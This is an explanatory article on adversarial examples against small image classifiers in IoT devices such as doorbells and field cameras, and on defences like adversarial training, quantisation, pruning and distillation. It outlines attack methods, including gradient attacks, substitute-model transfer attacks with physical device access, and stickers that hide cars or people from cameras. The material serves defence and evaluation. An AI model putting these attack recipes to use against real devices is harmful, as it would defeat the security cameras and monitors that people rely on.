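# Adversarial training for IoT image classifiers: why training against one attack family leaves models exposed to others

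## What are IoT image classifiers, and how are they attacked?

An Internet of Things (IoT) image classifier is a small neural network that runs on a household or industrial device with a network connection, such as a video doorbell or a camera in a field, and sorts each picture the device takes into one of a few categories. Like other image classifiers, it fails on adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network put them in the wrong category. The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which engineers train the network on such pictures. It tends to help against the kind of alteration used in training, but often helps much less against other kinds.

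### The devices and the models that fit on them

The standard vision task for very small devices is detecting whether a person is in view, according to *Wake Vision* (2024), which introduces a large set of training pictures for it. A battery-powered doorbell can run this check all the time and switch on the parts that use more power only when somebody is there. *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (Banbury, Reddi and colleagues, 2021) made the task an industry benchmark. Its reference model occupies 325 KB and labels pictures of 96 × 96 pixels "person" or "no person", with about 86% accuracy on the test pictures. A second model in the benchmark occupies only 96 KB and sorts the 32 × 32 pictures of CIFAR-10, a well-known research dataset, into ten classes such as cars, cats and ships. CIFAR-10 has little practical use, but its tiny pictures suit tiny models, and much of the research on attacks relies on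 it.

Raspberry Pi, which makes low-cost computer boards, describes on its website a parking monitor that watches an electric-car charger at an office. A classifier on the board decides whether a car is present, and the board smooths these answers over time and messages the staff when the charger becomes free or occupied. Farms use the same kind of hardware to spot crop disease. Samanta, Saha and Ghosh (2026), in *Edge AI and TinyML for Resource-Constrained Agriculture*, list a tomato-disease classifier that reached 92% accuracy on an ESP32-CAM, a cheap board with a camera, and a plant-disease classifier that took 7.6 milliseconds per picture on an Arduino board. They caution that many of the datasets behind such figures come from laboratories or greenhouses, so accuracy in a real field may well be lower.

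These devices all use a microcontroller, a single chip that combines a slow processor with a little memory and usually runs no operating system. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) reports that typical chips run at 40 to 400 MHz and draw power on the order of milliwatts, and that the machine-learning systems on them often have 64 to 256 kB of memory. *MCUNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that one popular chip has 320 kB of working memory and 1 MB of storage, compared with 4 GB of memory and at least 64 GB of storage in an iPhone 11.

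The chip's storage has to hold the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its working memory has to hold the activations, the intermediate results computed for each picture. ResNet-50, a common network for servers, needs about 100 times the chip's storage. Even MobileNetV2, which was designed for phones, needs 5.3 times the chip's working memory after compression to 8-bit numbers. Models for microcontrollers therefore have to be smaller still, and engineers have become good at shrinking them. *Tiny Machine Learning* (2024) describes a person detector that passes 90% accuracy within 32 kB of working memory, little enough for a chip that costs $1.60. High-end microcontrollers are also becoming more capable. Abushahla and colleagues list a recent one with 4.2 MB of working memory and a built-in accelerator for neural networks.

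Training such a model takes far more computing than running it, so engineers usually train it on servers and load only the finished network onto the device. (Training on the chip itself exists, but it remains rare.) Between the two steps comes quantisation, which replaces each 32-bit number in the network with a short integer, usually of 8 bits:

q = round(x / s + z), clipped to the 8-bit range

Here x is the original number, s is the step size, and z is an offset that makes zero map exactly to an integer. If the original numbers lie between −1 and 1, then s = 2/255, or about 0.008, and two numbers closer together than that may become the same integer. Abushahla and colleagues estimate that quantisation cuts memory use by a factor of four and energy per multiplication by a factor of about twenty. The loss in accuracy is often small. In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) quantised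 three small classifiers to 8 bits. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly, fell from 88.3% to 87.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.3% to 91.0% on person detection, and stayed at 97% on coffee-plant diseases.

Adversarial training adds no computation on the device at run time, which makes it attractive for chips with no computing power to spare. However, *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) points out that many embedded systems are difficult or impossible to update, so a weakness in the shipped model may last as long as the product does.

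### Measuring a change to a picture

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A 96 × 96 colour picture has 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, and researchers commonly scale them to run from 0 to 1. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the original picture x to get x′ = x + δ. Researchers who study such attacks must specify how large δ may be, and they use four measures of size, called norms.

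| Norm | What it measures | Size of δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest single change | 0.2 |
| L2 | the Euclidean length: the square root of the sum of squared changes | about 0.22 |
| L1 | the sum of absolute changes | 0.3 |
| L0 | the number of values that change (strictly speaking not a norm) | 2 |

The budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an image, measured by the chosen norm. Huckelberry and colleagues use ε = 8/255 under L∞, which they describe as the standard setting. An 8-bit camera records brightness in 256 levels, so this budget lets the attacker move every value in the picture up or down by up to eight levels.

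The choice of norm greatly affects how an attack changes an image. Costa and Pinto ran a range of attacks on a full-precision person detector and measured the perturbations under all four norms. One attack changed on average 46 of the image's 27,648 values, by as much as 0.32, leaving a few conspicuous specks. Another changed practically every value by no more than about 0.01, which spread a faint haze over the whole picture. Both attacks reduced the detector's accuracy to zero, and their perturbations had the same average L2 length, 0.81.

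The norm determines what an attacker can achieve, as a small example shows. Suppose a classifier has three inputs, computes a score with the weights w = (2, −1, 0.5), and outputs "person" whenever the score is above zero. The input x = (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) has a score of 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the output is "person". An attacker with ε = 0.1 wants to push the score below zero.

- Under L∞, the attacker may change every input by 0.1 and should move each one in the harmful direction: δ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1). The score moves by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35 and ends at −0.05. The attack succeeds.
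- Under L2, the best δ points straight against the weights, with length 0.1. The score moves by 0.1 × √(4 + 1 + 0.25), or about 0.23, and ends at about 0.07. The attack fails.
- Under L1, the attacker should spend the whole budget on the input with the largest weight. The score moves by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the attack fails.

An L0 budget limits how many inputs the attacker can change, but not by how much. If the budget is one input, the attacker sets the first one to 0, which moves the score by 0.6 and flips the answer.

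The same ε allows very different amounts of change under different norms, and the difference grows with the size of the picture. A perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 picture and about 5.2 on a 96 × 96 one. This difference does not mean that L∞ attacks are always stronger than L2 attacks. Robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore meaningful only when both the norm and the budget are stated.

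### Gradient attacks: FGSM and PGD

In the example above, the attacker could read the best perturbation off the weights. A neural network has no such fixed weights per input, but it has the next best thing. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for each value in the picture, whether a tiny increase would make the network's error larger or smaller. (The loss L is the quantity that training tries to reduce: the worse the network's answer, the higher the loss.) The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed in 2014, takes one full step in the harmful direction:

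x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(w, x, y))

Here w is the network's weights, y is the correct category, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value in the picture moves by exactly ε. For a linear score this is the worst possible L∞ change, as the example shows. For a real network it is only a good guess, because the gradient is computed at the original picture and may point in a different direction a short distance away.

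Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. It starts at a random point x₀ within the budget and then repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(w, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size, for instance 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. The operation Π, the projection, pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original picture back to the limit, and also keeps every value between 0 and 1. An attacker can run the whole procedure several times from different random points and keep the most harmful result. The basic iterative method, BIM, is nearly the same procedure without the random start.

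PGD also works with other norms. For L2, the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shrinks δ whenever it becomes too long. By convention, "PGD" without further detail means the L∞ version.

### What the attacker knows

Both formulas contain the weights w, so they assume an attacker who knows the network inside out. Costa and Pinto separate three levels of access. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, including, for a quantised network, the step sizes and offsets. A grey-box attacker knows none of this but can submit pictures and read the probability that the network assigns to each category. A black-box attacker can submit pictures too, but learns only the final answer. (Some authors use "black-box" for both of the last two.)

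Most real devices fall at the restrictive end. Huckelberry and colleagues argue that small chips usually output only a label, for example by raising the voltage on a pin when a person appears, because computing and transmitting probabilities takes effort and leaks information. Quantisation also hinders gradient attacks. Rounding makes the network's output change in steps, so its gradient is zero within each step and undefined at the jumps between them. Even an attacker who has extracted every integer from the chip therefore cannot compute a useful gradient directly.

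None of this keeps a determined attacker out, because perturbations that fool one network often fool another that does the same task, which makes transfer attacks possible. Huckelberry and colleagues carried out such an attack on a quantised CIFAR-10 classifier. They assumed an attacker who has temporary physical access to the device and can feed it pictures in place of the camera. They submitted 50,000 pictures, recorded the labels, and trained a substitute network on them until it agreed with the target on 82 to 84% of pictures. They then ran PGD on the substitute, where gradients are available, and gave the resulting pictures to the target, whose accuracy fell from 85.3% to 38.0%. They estimate that the queries would take between half an hour and three and a half hours, depending on the chip. The attacker needs to make these queries only once and can then attack any number of pictures.

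### Sorting attacks by family and by search method

Every attack combines an attack family with a search method, and the two choices are largely independent. The attack family is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as "every value by at most 8/255" or "any 50 values by any amount". The search method is the procedure for finding a harmful change within that set. The table sorts the common attacks by family and search method, and its descriptions of attacks under a norm largely follow Costa and Pinto's.

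| Attack | Family | Search method |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ | one gradient step |
| BIM, PGD | L∞ | repeated gradient steps |
| DeepFool | L2 | gradients; repeated moves toward the nearest point where the answer changes |
| Carlini–Wagner (C&W) | L2 in its best-known form; L0 and L∞ forms exist | gradients; finds the smallest change that works |
| EAD | L1, combined with L2 | gradients; a variant of C&W |
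| JSMA | L0 | gradients; changes the most influential values first |
| ZOO | L2 | score queries; estimates gradients from probabilities |
| Square Attack | L∞ or L2 | score queries; tries random square patches of noise |
| Boundary Attack, GeoDA | L2 | label queries |
| Rotation | small turns of the picture | trial of many angles, or gradients |
| Patch | any change inside a small region | usually gradients, often on a substitute network |
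| Semantic attack | fog, blur, colour shifts | trial of many settings, or gradients |

The table has no row for transfer because an attacker can build almost any of these attacks on one network and use it on another. It also omits AutoAttack, a popular test suite, because the suite combines three gradient-based search methods with one based on score queries and runs them under whichever norm the tester picks.

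The last three rows lie outside the four norms, or at least fit them badly. Turning a picture by a few degrees changes almost every pixel value near an edge within it, many by a large amount, so a rotation that a person would barely notice exceeds any reasonable L∞ or L2 budget. Fog and colour shifts behave the same way. Patches resemble L0 attacks because they change a few values by a lot, but those values must be side by side. This makes patches practical, since an attacker can print a sticker but can't change scattered pixels inside a stranger's doorbell. Huckelberry and colleagues describe a sticker on a number plate that hides a car from a parking monitor and a pattern on clothing that hides its wearer from a security camera. Such an object works on every frame, so smoothing like the charger monitor's would offer little protection.

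### Two meanings of "unseen"

Researchers often ask whether a defence holds against "unseen" attacks, meaning those not used in training. Suppose engineers train a doorbell's classifier against PGD with ε = 8/255 and then test it with Square Attack under L∞ at the same ε. Square Attack is unseen, but every change it can make to a picture lies within the set that PGD was already searching. If the classifier is correct throughout that set, Square Attack must fail, and so must any other attack limited to that set. If Square Attack succeeds where PGD failed, PGD missed harmful perturbations in the set, perhaps because of gradient masking, where a network's gradients give the attack poor directions for its search.

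A sticker attack belongs to a different family from L∞ changes, and it produces pictures outside the set that the training covered. A classifier that correctly handled every L∞ change up to 8/255 could still fail on every sticker, even if the training procedure had no faults. A larger budget under the same norm causes a milder version of this problem, since 16/255 also permits pictures that training at 8/255 never included.

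Papers on IoT devices often do not distinguish between the two meanings. Costa and Pinto list the attacks on which earlier work had tested each defence. For adversarial training with PGD, they list FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, JSMA and C&W, which span at least three families. For a variant that borrows adversarial examples from other networks, they list FGSM, BIM and PGD, which all belong to one family. These three attacks are different ways of searching the same set of perturbations, so testing against all of them does not show breadth.

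*Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026), a broader review of 50 studies, also sorts attacks mainly by mechanism. Most of the studies concern sensor readings and network traffic rather than images. The review puts FGSM, PGD and C&W in a single "gradient-based" class, although C&W in its usual form works under a different norm from the other two. It rates adversarial training among the defences "least robust to novel or adaptive threats". That may be right, but "novel" could mean either a new search method or a new attack family. A more thorough search during training can help against a new search method, but it gives no reason to expect protection against a new family, such as stickers.

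## How does adversarial training work, and how is it fitted to small devices?

Ordinary training shows a network many labelled pictures and adjusts its weights to lower the average loss. In adversarial training, an attack alters the pictures before each adjustment to raise the loss as far as it can, within a fixed limit on how much each picture can change. The network then trains on the altered pictures with their original labels. But a network small enough for a microcontroller has little capacity to learn from such pictures.

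### The min–max objective

Aleksander Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017, as one optimisation problem nested inside another. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it in nearly this way:

min over w of E [ max over δ in S of L(w, x + δ, y) ]

In this formula, L(w, x + δ, y) is the loss on the altered picture, with the same symbols as in the attack formulas. S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, usually every δ that changes no value by more than 8/255. The inner "max" finds the most harmful perturbation in S for this picture and these weights. E is the average over all pairs (x, y) of picture and category that the network might be given, though in practice engineers average over the training pictures. The outer "min" selects the weights that minimize the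 average worst-case loss.

Only S in the formula depends on the attack family. If S is the L∞ set, a low loss means that the network answers correctly under small changes to every pixel value. The loss does not depend on how the network classifies a picture with a sticker on it.

Nobody can exactly solve the inner problem, finding the most harmful perturbation, for a real network. Khamaiseh, Jost and colleagues note in *Powerful & Generalizable, Why not both?* (2025) that it is NP-hard because the loss has many separate peaks as the image varies. Training therefore uses an attack, usually PGD, to find a perturbation that is harmful enough, and the network learns only from the perturbations this attack finds.

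### One training step

With a PGD attack of K steps, one step of training goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures, for example 128 of them.
2. Run K steps of PGD on each picture, while the weights stay fixed.
3. Run the network on the altered pictures, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and update them: w ← w − η · ∇_w L(w, x + δ, y), where η is the learning rate.
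4. Throw the altered pictures away and take the next batch.

A typical setting is K = 10 steps of size 2/255, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Regenerating the adversarial examples during training matters because the attack targets the network's current weights. Old examples become much less effective once the weights change, so a fixed set made in advance is a poor substitute.

The three-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) shows the effect of such a step. It gave the picture (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) a score of 0.3, and the worst L∞ change of size 0.1 turned the picture into (0.2, 0.6, 0.3) and lowered the score to −0.05. If the loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)), a common choice for two categories, and the learning rate is 1, training on the altered picture moves the weights to about (2.10, −0.69, 0.65). The unaltered picture now scores 0.55, and the worst change of size 0.1 lowers that only to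 0.20, so the attack fails.

A single ordinary step on the unaltered picture would also have stopped this attack, but with a smaller margin of 0.15. The margin is smaller because the ordinary step raises the total size of the weights from 3.5 to about 3.59, whereas the adversarial step lowers it to about 3.45. The larger this total, the further an L∞ attacker can push a linear score. Such differences add up over thousands of steps.

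### What it costs, and who pays

Each attack step runs the network forward to get the loss and backward to get the gradient, which takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training step. K attack steps and one weight update therefore take about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) accordingly put the added time at seven times that of ordinary training when K is 7, in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*.

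The K + 1 rule slightly overstates the computation needed. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the operations in units of one forward run. An ordinary training step takes 3 units, one for the forward run and two for the backward run. An attack step takes 2, because its backward run computes the gradient only for the picture, not for the weights, and so takes one unit. Ten attack steps plus an ordinary step take 23 units, a little under eight times as much as an ordinary step alone. The version that Bartoldson and colleagues used, with a loss called TRADES, takes 27 units, or nine times as much.

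The extra computation all happens on the server, since the finished network runs on the device exactly like an ordinary one of the same design. For a model of a few hundred kilobytes, even nine times as much training computation is unlikely to be a problem. It becomes a serious burden for the very large networks that hold the records.

### Variants of the method

The earliest version, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed together with FGSM, mixes unaltered and altered pictures:

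a · L(w, x, y) + (1 − a) · L(w, x + δ, y)

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the unaltered pictures count in training. Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered pictures, which amounts to *a* = 0. Raising *a* usually improves accuracy on unaltered pictures but reduces protection against attacks.

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, strikes this balance in another way:

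L(w, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the categories, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another, with zero meaning they agree. Training on the clean loss and the KL term together teaches the network to classify the unaltered picture correctly and to give the same answer after the attack. The KL term does not include the correct category y, so the attack uses whatever perturbation it finds that changes the output most.

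Suppose a doorbell's classifier gives "person" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a person, and 0.6 after the attack. The clean loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.11. The KL term is about 0.226, which becomes 1.13 when multiplied by β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used. Training will therefore mainly push the two predictions to agree. A smaller β would give more weight to clean accuracy.

One-step training replaces PGD with FGSM, which cuts the computation to about twice that of ordinary training, but the resulting network can still fail against stronger attacks. Khamaiseh and colleagues tested a large network trained this way on CIFAR-10. It had 81.55% robust accuracy under FGSM, but only 0.04% under PGD with 20 steps and zero under AutoAttack. These attacks may all come from the L∞ family, in which case the network failed against a better search method within that family because it had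 overfitted to the one-step attack. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter showed in 2020 that one-step training can work if the step starts from a random point within the budget. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists their model at 43.21% robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public ranking that tests models with AutoAttack. This is far below the top models, but respectable for the amount of computation used.

Ensemble adversarial training, which Florian Tramèr and colleagues proposed in 2017, takes some of its adversarial examples from other networks. The engineer first trains a few networks in the ordinary way and freezes them. In each batch, the attack runs either on one of the frozen networks or on the network in training. A network that trains only on its own adversarial examples can lower its loss by distorting its gradients so that the attack fails. It can't weaken attacks on the frozen networks this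 way, because training doesn't change their gradients. The method suits IoT devices in principle, because an attacker who can see only the device's outputs will probably build the attack on a substitute network. However, examples from another network under the same L∞ budget still belong to the same attack family.

*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes further variants that soften the labels of altered pictures, add synthetic training pictures, or also perturb the weights during training. These change the loss, the data or the update, but not S.

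### The price in clean accuracy, and the best results so far

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without saying what the same network would have reached under ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, filled in the missing comparison for models on RobustBench. Across 98 CIFAR-10 models tested under L∞ at 8/255, average clean accuracy was 87.5% and average robust accuracy 53.4%. The models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design. The gap was smaller, at 3.5 points, for models built against L2 changes of up to 0.5, which Bunzel considers a weaker threat. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories in place of ten, the L∞ gap was 17.5 points. (Where Bunzel could match the design exactly, that figure was 14.0.)

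The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained model to 71% in 2023, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). Bartoldson and colleagues then reached 73.71% with a WideResNet-94-16 network and 500 million training samples, most of them synthetic. CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images.

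The best model in Bunzel's comparison has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) produced it in *MeanSparse* by modifying an adversarially trained network without retraining it. Their operator replaces any intermediate value in the network that lies close to its usual average with that average. This removes small variations that carry little information about the picture but that an attacker could exploit. It also makes the gradient zero in those places, which is a reason for some caution about the gain in robustness, although AutoAttack includes one attack that needs no gradients.

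This network has roughly 365 million weights, judging by the sizes of shallower networks in the same family. At 8 bits each, they would fill about 365 MB. The popular microcontroller with 1 MB of storage could hold less than 0.3% of them, and the CIFAR-10 model in the MLPerf Tiny benchmark is nearly 4,000 times smaller than this network. We can therefore infer little from RobustBench's leading results about what a camera in a field can achieve.

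From more than 200 training runs, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, however much computing goes into training. Part of the reason is that some attacked pictures in the test no longer clearly show their original category. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that the team's best network got wrong, and found 727 like this. The team estimates that people would also score about 90% on the whole attacked test set. Three people are a small sample, but the finding suggests that an 8/255 budget on 32 × 32 pictures sometimes changes what a picture shows, and nobody should expect a classifier to withstand that.

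### Why small networks gain less

An ordinary classifier needs a boundary that separates the training pictures of one category from those of another. A robust classifier must also keep that boundary outside a box around each picture, which contains every altered version the attacker can produce. The boundary has to bend around many such boxes, and a complicated boundary takes many weights to describe. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the main reason robustness is hard to keep when a network shrinks. A network without enough capacity learns a compromise boundary that lowers both clean and robust accuracy.

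Results on small networks broadly fit this explanation. Li and colleagues used ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights and would fit in a microcontroller's storage at 8 bits per weight. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.2% with ordinary training and 77.1% with adversarial training. This 15-point drop is about twice Bunzel's average. The adversarially trained network had 46.4% robust accuracy under PGD. Size may not explain the whole difference from Bunzel's average, since many of the models on RobustBench also had better training recipes and additional data.

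*ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) reports results for two networks trained in the same way with TRADES. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, with 23.5 million weights, reached 84.7% clean accuracy and 52.6% under 20-step PGD. MobileNetV3, a phone network with 4.2 million weights, reached 80.0% and 48.6%. On CIFAR-100, however, the smaller network was slightly more accurate under attack, at 27.2% compared with 25.8%. Size and design both matter, but a comparison of two networks can't separate their effects.

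Longer training can make up for some of the missing size. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million weights with the same amount of computation as an earlier record holder of 267 million. The smaller network trained on more images and reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the larger one. They estimate that an engineer can halve the size of a well-chosen network and keep its performance by using only about 10% more training computation. This is useful for anyone who trains a model once on a server and runs it on a million devices. However, the smallest network in their experiments had 6 million weights, about six times what the 1 MB chip can store, and it is not yet known whether the estimate holds at a few hundred thousand weights.

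Adversarial training can also indirectly increase the memory and energy a device needs. If the robust version of a network is no longer accurate enough for the product, the engineer has to choose a larger network.

### Quantising a robust network

An engineer with a robust full-precision network still has to convert its weights to short integers. Most microcontroller projects do this after training. The alternative is quantisation-aware training, in which the network computes each answer with rounded numbers during training, so the loss includes the error that rounding causes. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the backward pass usually skips it. Training then updates the full-precision weights and rounds them again for the next forward pass.

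Li and colleagues tried several combinations of these steps with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The table gives their results at 8 bits, under PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Initial training | Quantisation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | afterwards | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | afterwards | 77.0% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial | in the loop, on unaltered pictures | 90.5% | 0.03% |
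| Adversarial | in the loop, on adversarial examples | 77.4% | 47.4% |
| Ordinary | in the loop, on adversarial examples | 67.2% | 36.9% |
| None | in the loop, on adversarial examples | 74.4% | 46.8% |

At 8 bits, quantising after training is the simplest option and works about as well as any other. The third combination is dangerous because fine-tuning the robust network on unaltered pictures for 60 passes through the data raised clean accuracy by more than 13 points but removed almost all of the protection. An engineer who looked only at clean accuracy would mistake this for an improvement. Any later retraining on ordinary pictures, for example to adapt a camera to a new site, presumably carries the same risk.

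The fifth row shows that a network trained normally, with adversarial examples added only during quantisation, did worse on both measures than one trained on adversarial examples from the start.

Below 8 bits, accuracy changes slowly and then abruptly. Quantising the robust network to 4 bits after training left 76.2% clean and 47.8% robust accuracy. The robust figure is slightly higher than at full precision, but this may not reflect greater robustness, since rounding can weaken PGD itself. At 2 bits, none of the versions that used adversarial training gave a working network. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) similarly reports that, with very few bits, adversarially trained models lost more accuracy than ordinary ones. The proposed explanation is that adversarial training reshapes the decision boundary without accounting for rounding, which then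 shifts it.

### Pruning with robustness in the objective

Pruning removes weights that a network can do without. The classic recipe deletes the smallest weights and retrains the rest briefly. A weight that hardly affects unaltered pictures may still matter under attack, however, so robust pruning chooses the weights by their effect on the adversarial loss:

min over m of E [ max over δ in S of L(w ⊙ m, x + δ, y) ], where m keeps at most k weights

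Here m is a mask, a list with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight deleted, and w ⊙ m is the network after the deletions. There are too many masks to try them all, so *HYDRA* (2020) gives each weight an adjustable importance score, trains the scores on adversarial examples, and deletes the weights with the lowest scores.

Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 such methods and retested the available ones under the same conditions, using AutoAttack at 8/255. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights. All of these methods delete individual weights.

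| Method | Robust accuracy, 90% of weights removed | Robust accuracy, 99% removed |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 45.4% | 45.5% |
| FlyingBird | 46.5% | 42.0% |
| HYDRA | 43.3% | 38.8% |
| PwoA | 45.4% | 29.0% |
| Smallest weights, same share in every layer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Smallest weights, share adjusted per layer | 42.2% | 37.0% |

HARP cut a full network with 49.5% robust accuracy down to about 110,000 weights, losing about four points of that accuracy. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 81.3% to 83.1%, which is higher than that of Li and colleagues' ResNet-20. This suggests that training a large robust network and pruning it can work better than training a small one from the start, though the two experiments differ too much to prove it. *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (2024), which presents HARP, reports a working network even with 99.9% of the weights removed.

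The best-performing methods, HARP and FlyingBird, both look for the right share of weights to remove from each layer. As the last two rows of the table show, even the naive rule of deleting the smallest weights gained seven points at 99% once the share could differ between layers. It then beat several of the more elaborate methods.

These figures overstate the method's benefit for microcontrollers. Deleting scattered weights leaves gaps throughout the network, which barely speed up ordinary processors, and the chip also has to store the positions of the remaining weights. Removing whole filters, the groups of weights that each detect one pattern, makes the network itself smaller but reduces accuracy more. The best method in that test, TwinRep, kept 44.3% robust and 78.4% clean accuracy with 90% of the weights removed. That leaves about 1.1 million weights, slightly too many to fit in 1 MB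 of storage at 8 bits each.

Piras and colleagues also found that published figures for robust accuracy were often too high. Where the original papers had used PGD alone, AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 1.7 to 6.4 points. Of the three leading methods, FlyingBird was usually the most robust only at perturbation budgets close to 8/255, the standard value for training and testing. HARP did better against smaller perturbations and HYDRA against larger ones.

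### Distilling a large robust network into a small one

In distillation, a large network, the teacher, supplies the training targets for a small one, the student. A label says only "cat". The teacher's output might say 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% everything else, and this gives the student more to learn from. For robust distillation, engineers first train the teacher adversarially. A widely used method, RSLAD, then trains the student on this loss:

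(1 − α) · KL( S(x), T(x) ) + α · KL( S(x + δ), T(x) )

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, and S(x) and T(x) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities (this S is unrelated to the set of perturbations). The attack chooses δ to push the student's probabilities on the altered image as far as possible from the teacher's on the unaltered one. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on the unaltered image even under attack. The teacher stays on the server.

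Mousavi and colleagues compared distillation with direct training. Distillation from a WideResNet-34-10 teacher raised MobileNetV3's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.0% to 81.2% on clean images and from 48.6% to 50.5% under PGD. The larger ResNet-50 gained 1.3 points in clean accuracy and nothing under attack. Distillation helped the small network more under attack, but the gain of about two points was smaller than the initial four-point gap between the two networks.

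A robust teacher can make its student less robust. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports tests of many RobustBench teachers, each with six distillation methods and a ResNet-18 student. This student scored 46.46% under AutoAttack when trained directly with TRADES. Some teachers raised the average by more than three points, while others left the student more than three points below its score without a teacher. Engineers therefore need to test the student, because a teacher's high rank does not guarantee a robust student. Recent refinements bring only small gains. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) reports an advantage of at most 0.72 points over strong earlier methods.

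A maker of many different devices may also need a student of a different size for each chip, and each student needs its own training run. ProARD instead trains one large network whose parts can also work as smaller networks, then selects a suitable part for each device. Mousavi and colleagues estimate that, for 50 devices, this takes one sixtieth of the computation needed to distill each student separately. The MobileNet version reached 50.9% accuracy under PGD, about the same as ordinary distillation, but it has 5.3 million weights and is meant for devices closer to a phone than to a doorbell's microcontroller.

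To make a network that would fit on such a chip, Li and colleagues combined distillation with quantisation. They quantised the adversarially trained ResNet-20 using a robust network's outputs as targets, so they did not have to generate new adversarial examples. With a tenth of the training images, the 8-bit network reached 77.4% clean accuracy and 48.1% robust accuracy under PGD, slightly more than the full-precision original.

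## How much protection carries over from one attack family to another?

Researchers usually test a robust classifier with the same L∞ changes used in training, up to 8/255. Protection against other attack families varies widely. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against L∞ changes typically withstands small L2 changes about as well, slightly resists some attacks that add snow-like patterns or warp the image, and misclassifies most images under L1 changes, which can be concentrated on a few pixel values. A weak attack can make protection appear to carry over when it doesn't, and a badly matched perturbation budget can make protection look stronger or weaker than it is.

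### Why a failed attack proves little

Researchers measure robust accuracy by running an attack that searches for a harmful perturbation to each image. Finding one proves that the image is vulnerable, but the attack may miss perturbations that exist. Measured robust accuracy on a given set of images can therefore be too high but never too low.

Gradient masking is a common reason for such misses. The three-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) gives the picture (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) a score of 0.3, which the worst L∞ change of 0.1 lowers to −0.05. Multiplying every weight by 1,000 raises the score to 300, and the same change lowers it to −50, so the classifier is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the loss ln(1 + e^(−score)) is now almost flat at this picture. Its slope with respect to the score was about −0.43 at a score of 0.3, and at 300 it is about −10⁻¹³⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds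 to zero. A zero gradient gives FGSM no direction for changing the picture and leaves PGD at its starting point, so the picture is wrongly counted as robust.

Training can unintentionally produce milder forms of gradient masking, and rounding in quantised networks has a similar effect. According to *Auto-ART*, J. W. Li, R.-W. Liang and colleagues found in 2025 that even TRADES masks gradients at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and β.

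AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein proposed in 2020, guards against the usual mistakes by running four attacks in turn. The first two are versions of PGD that shorten their own steps when progress stalls. One of them raises the usual loss, and the other raises this quantity:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

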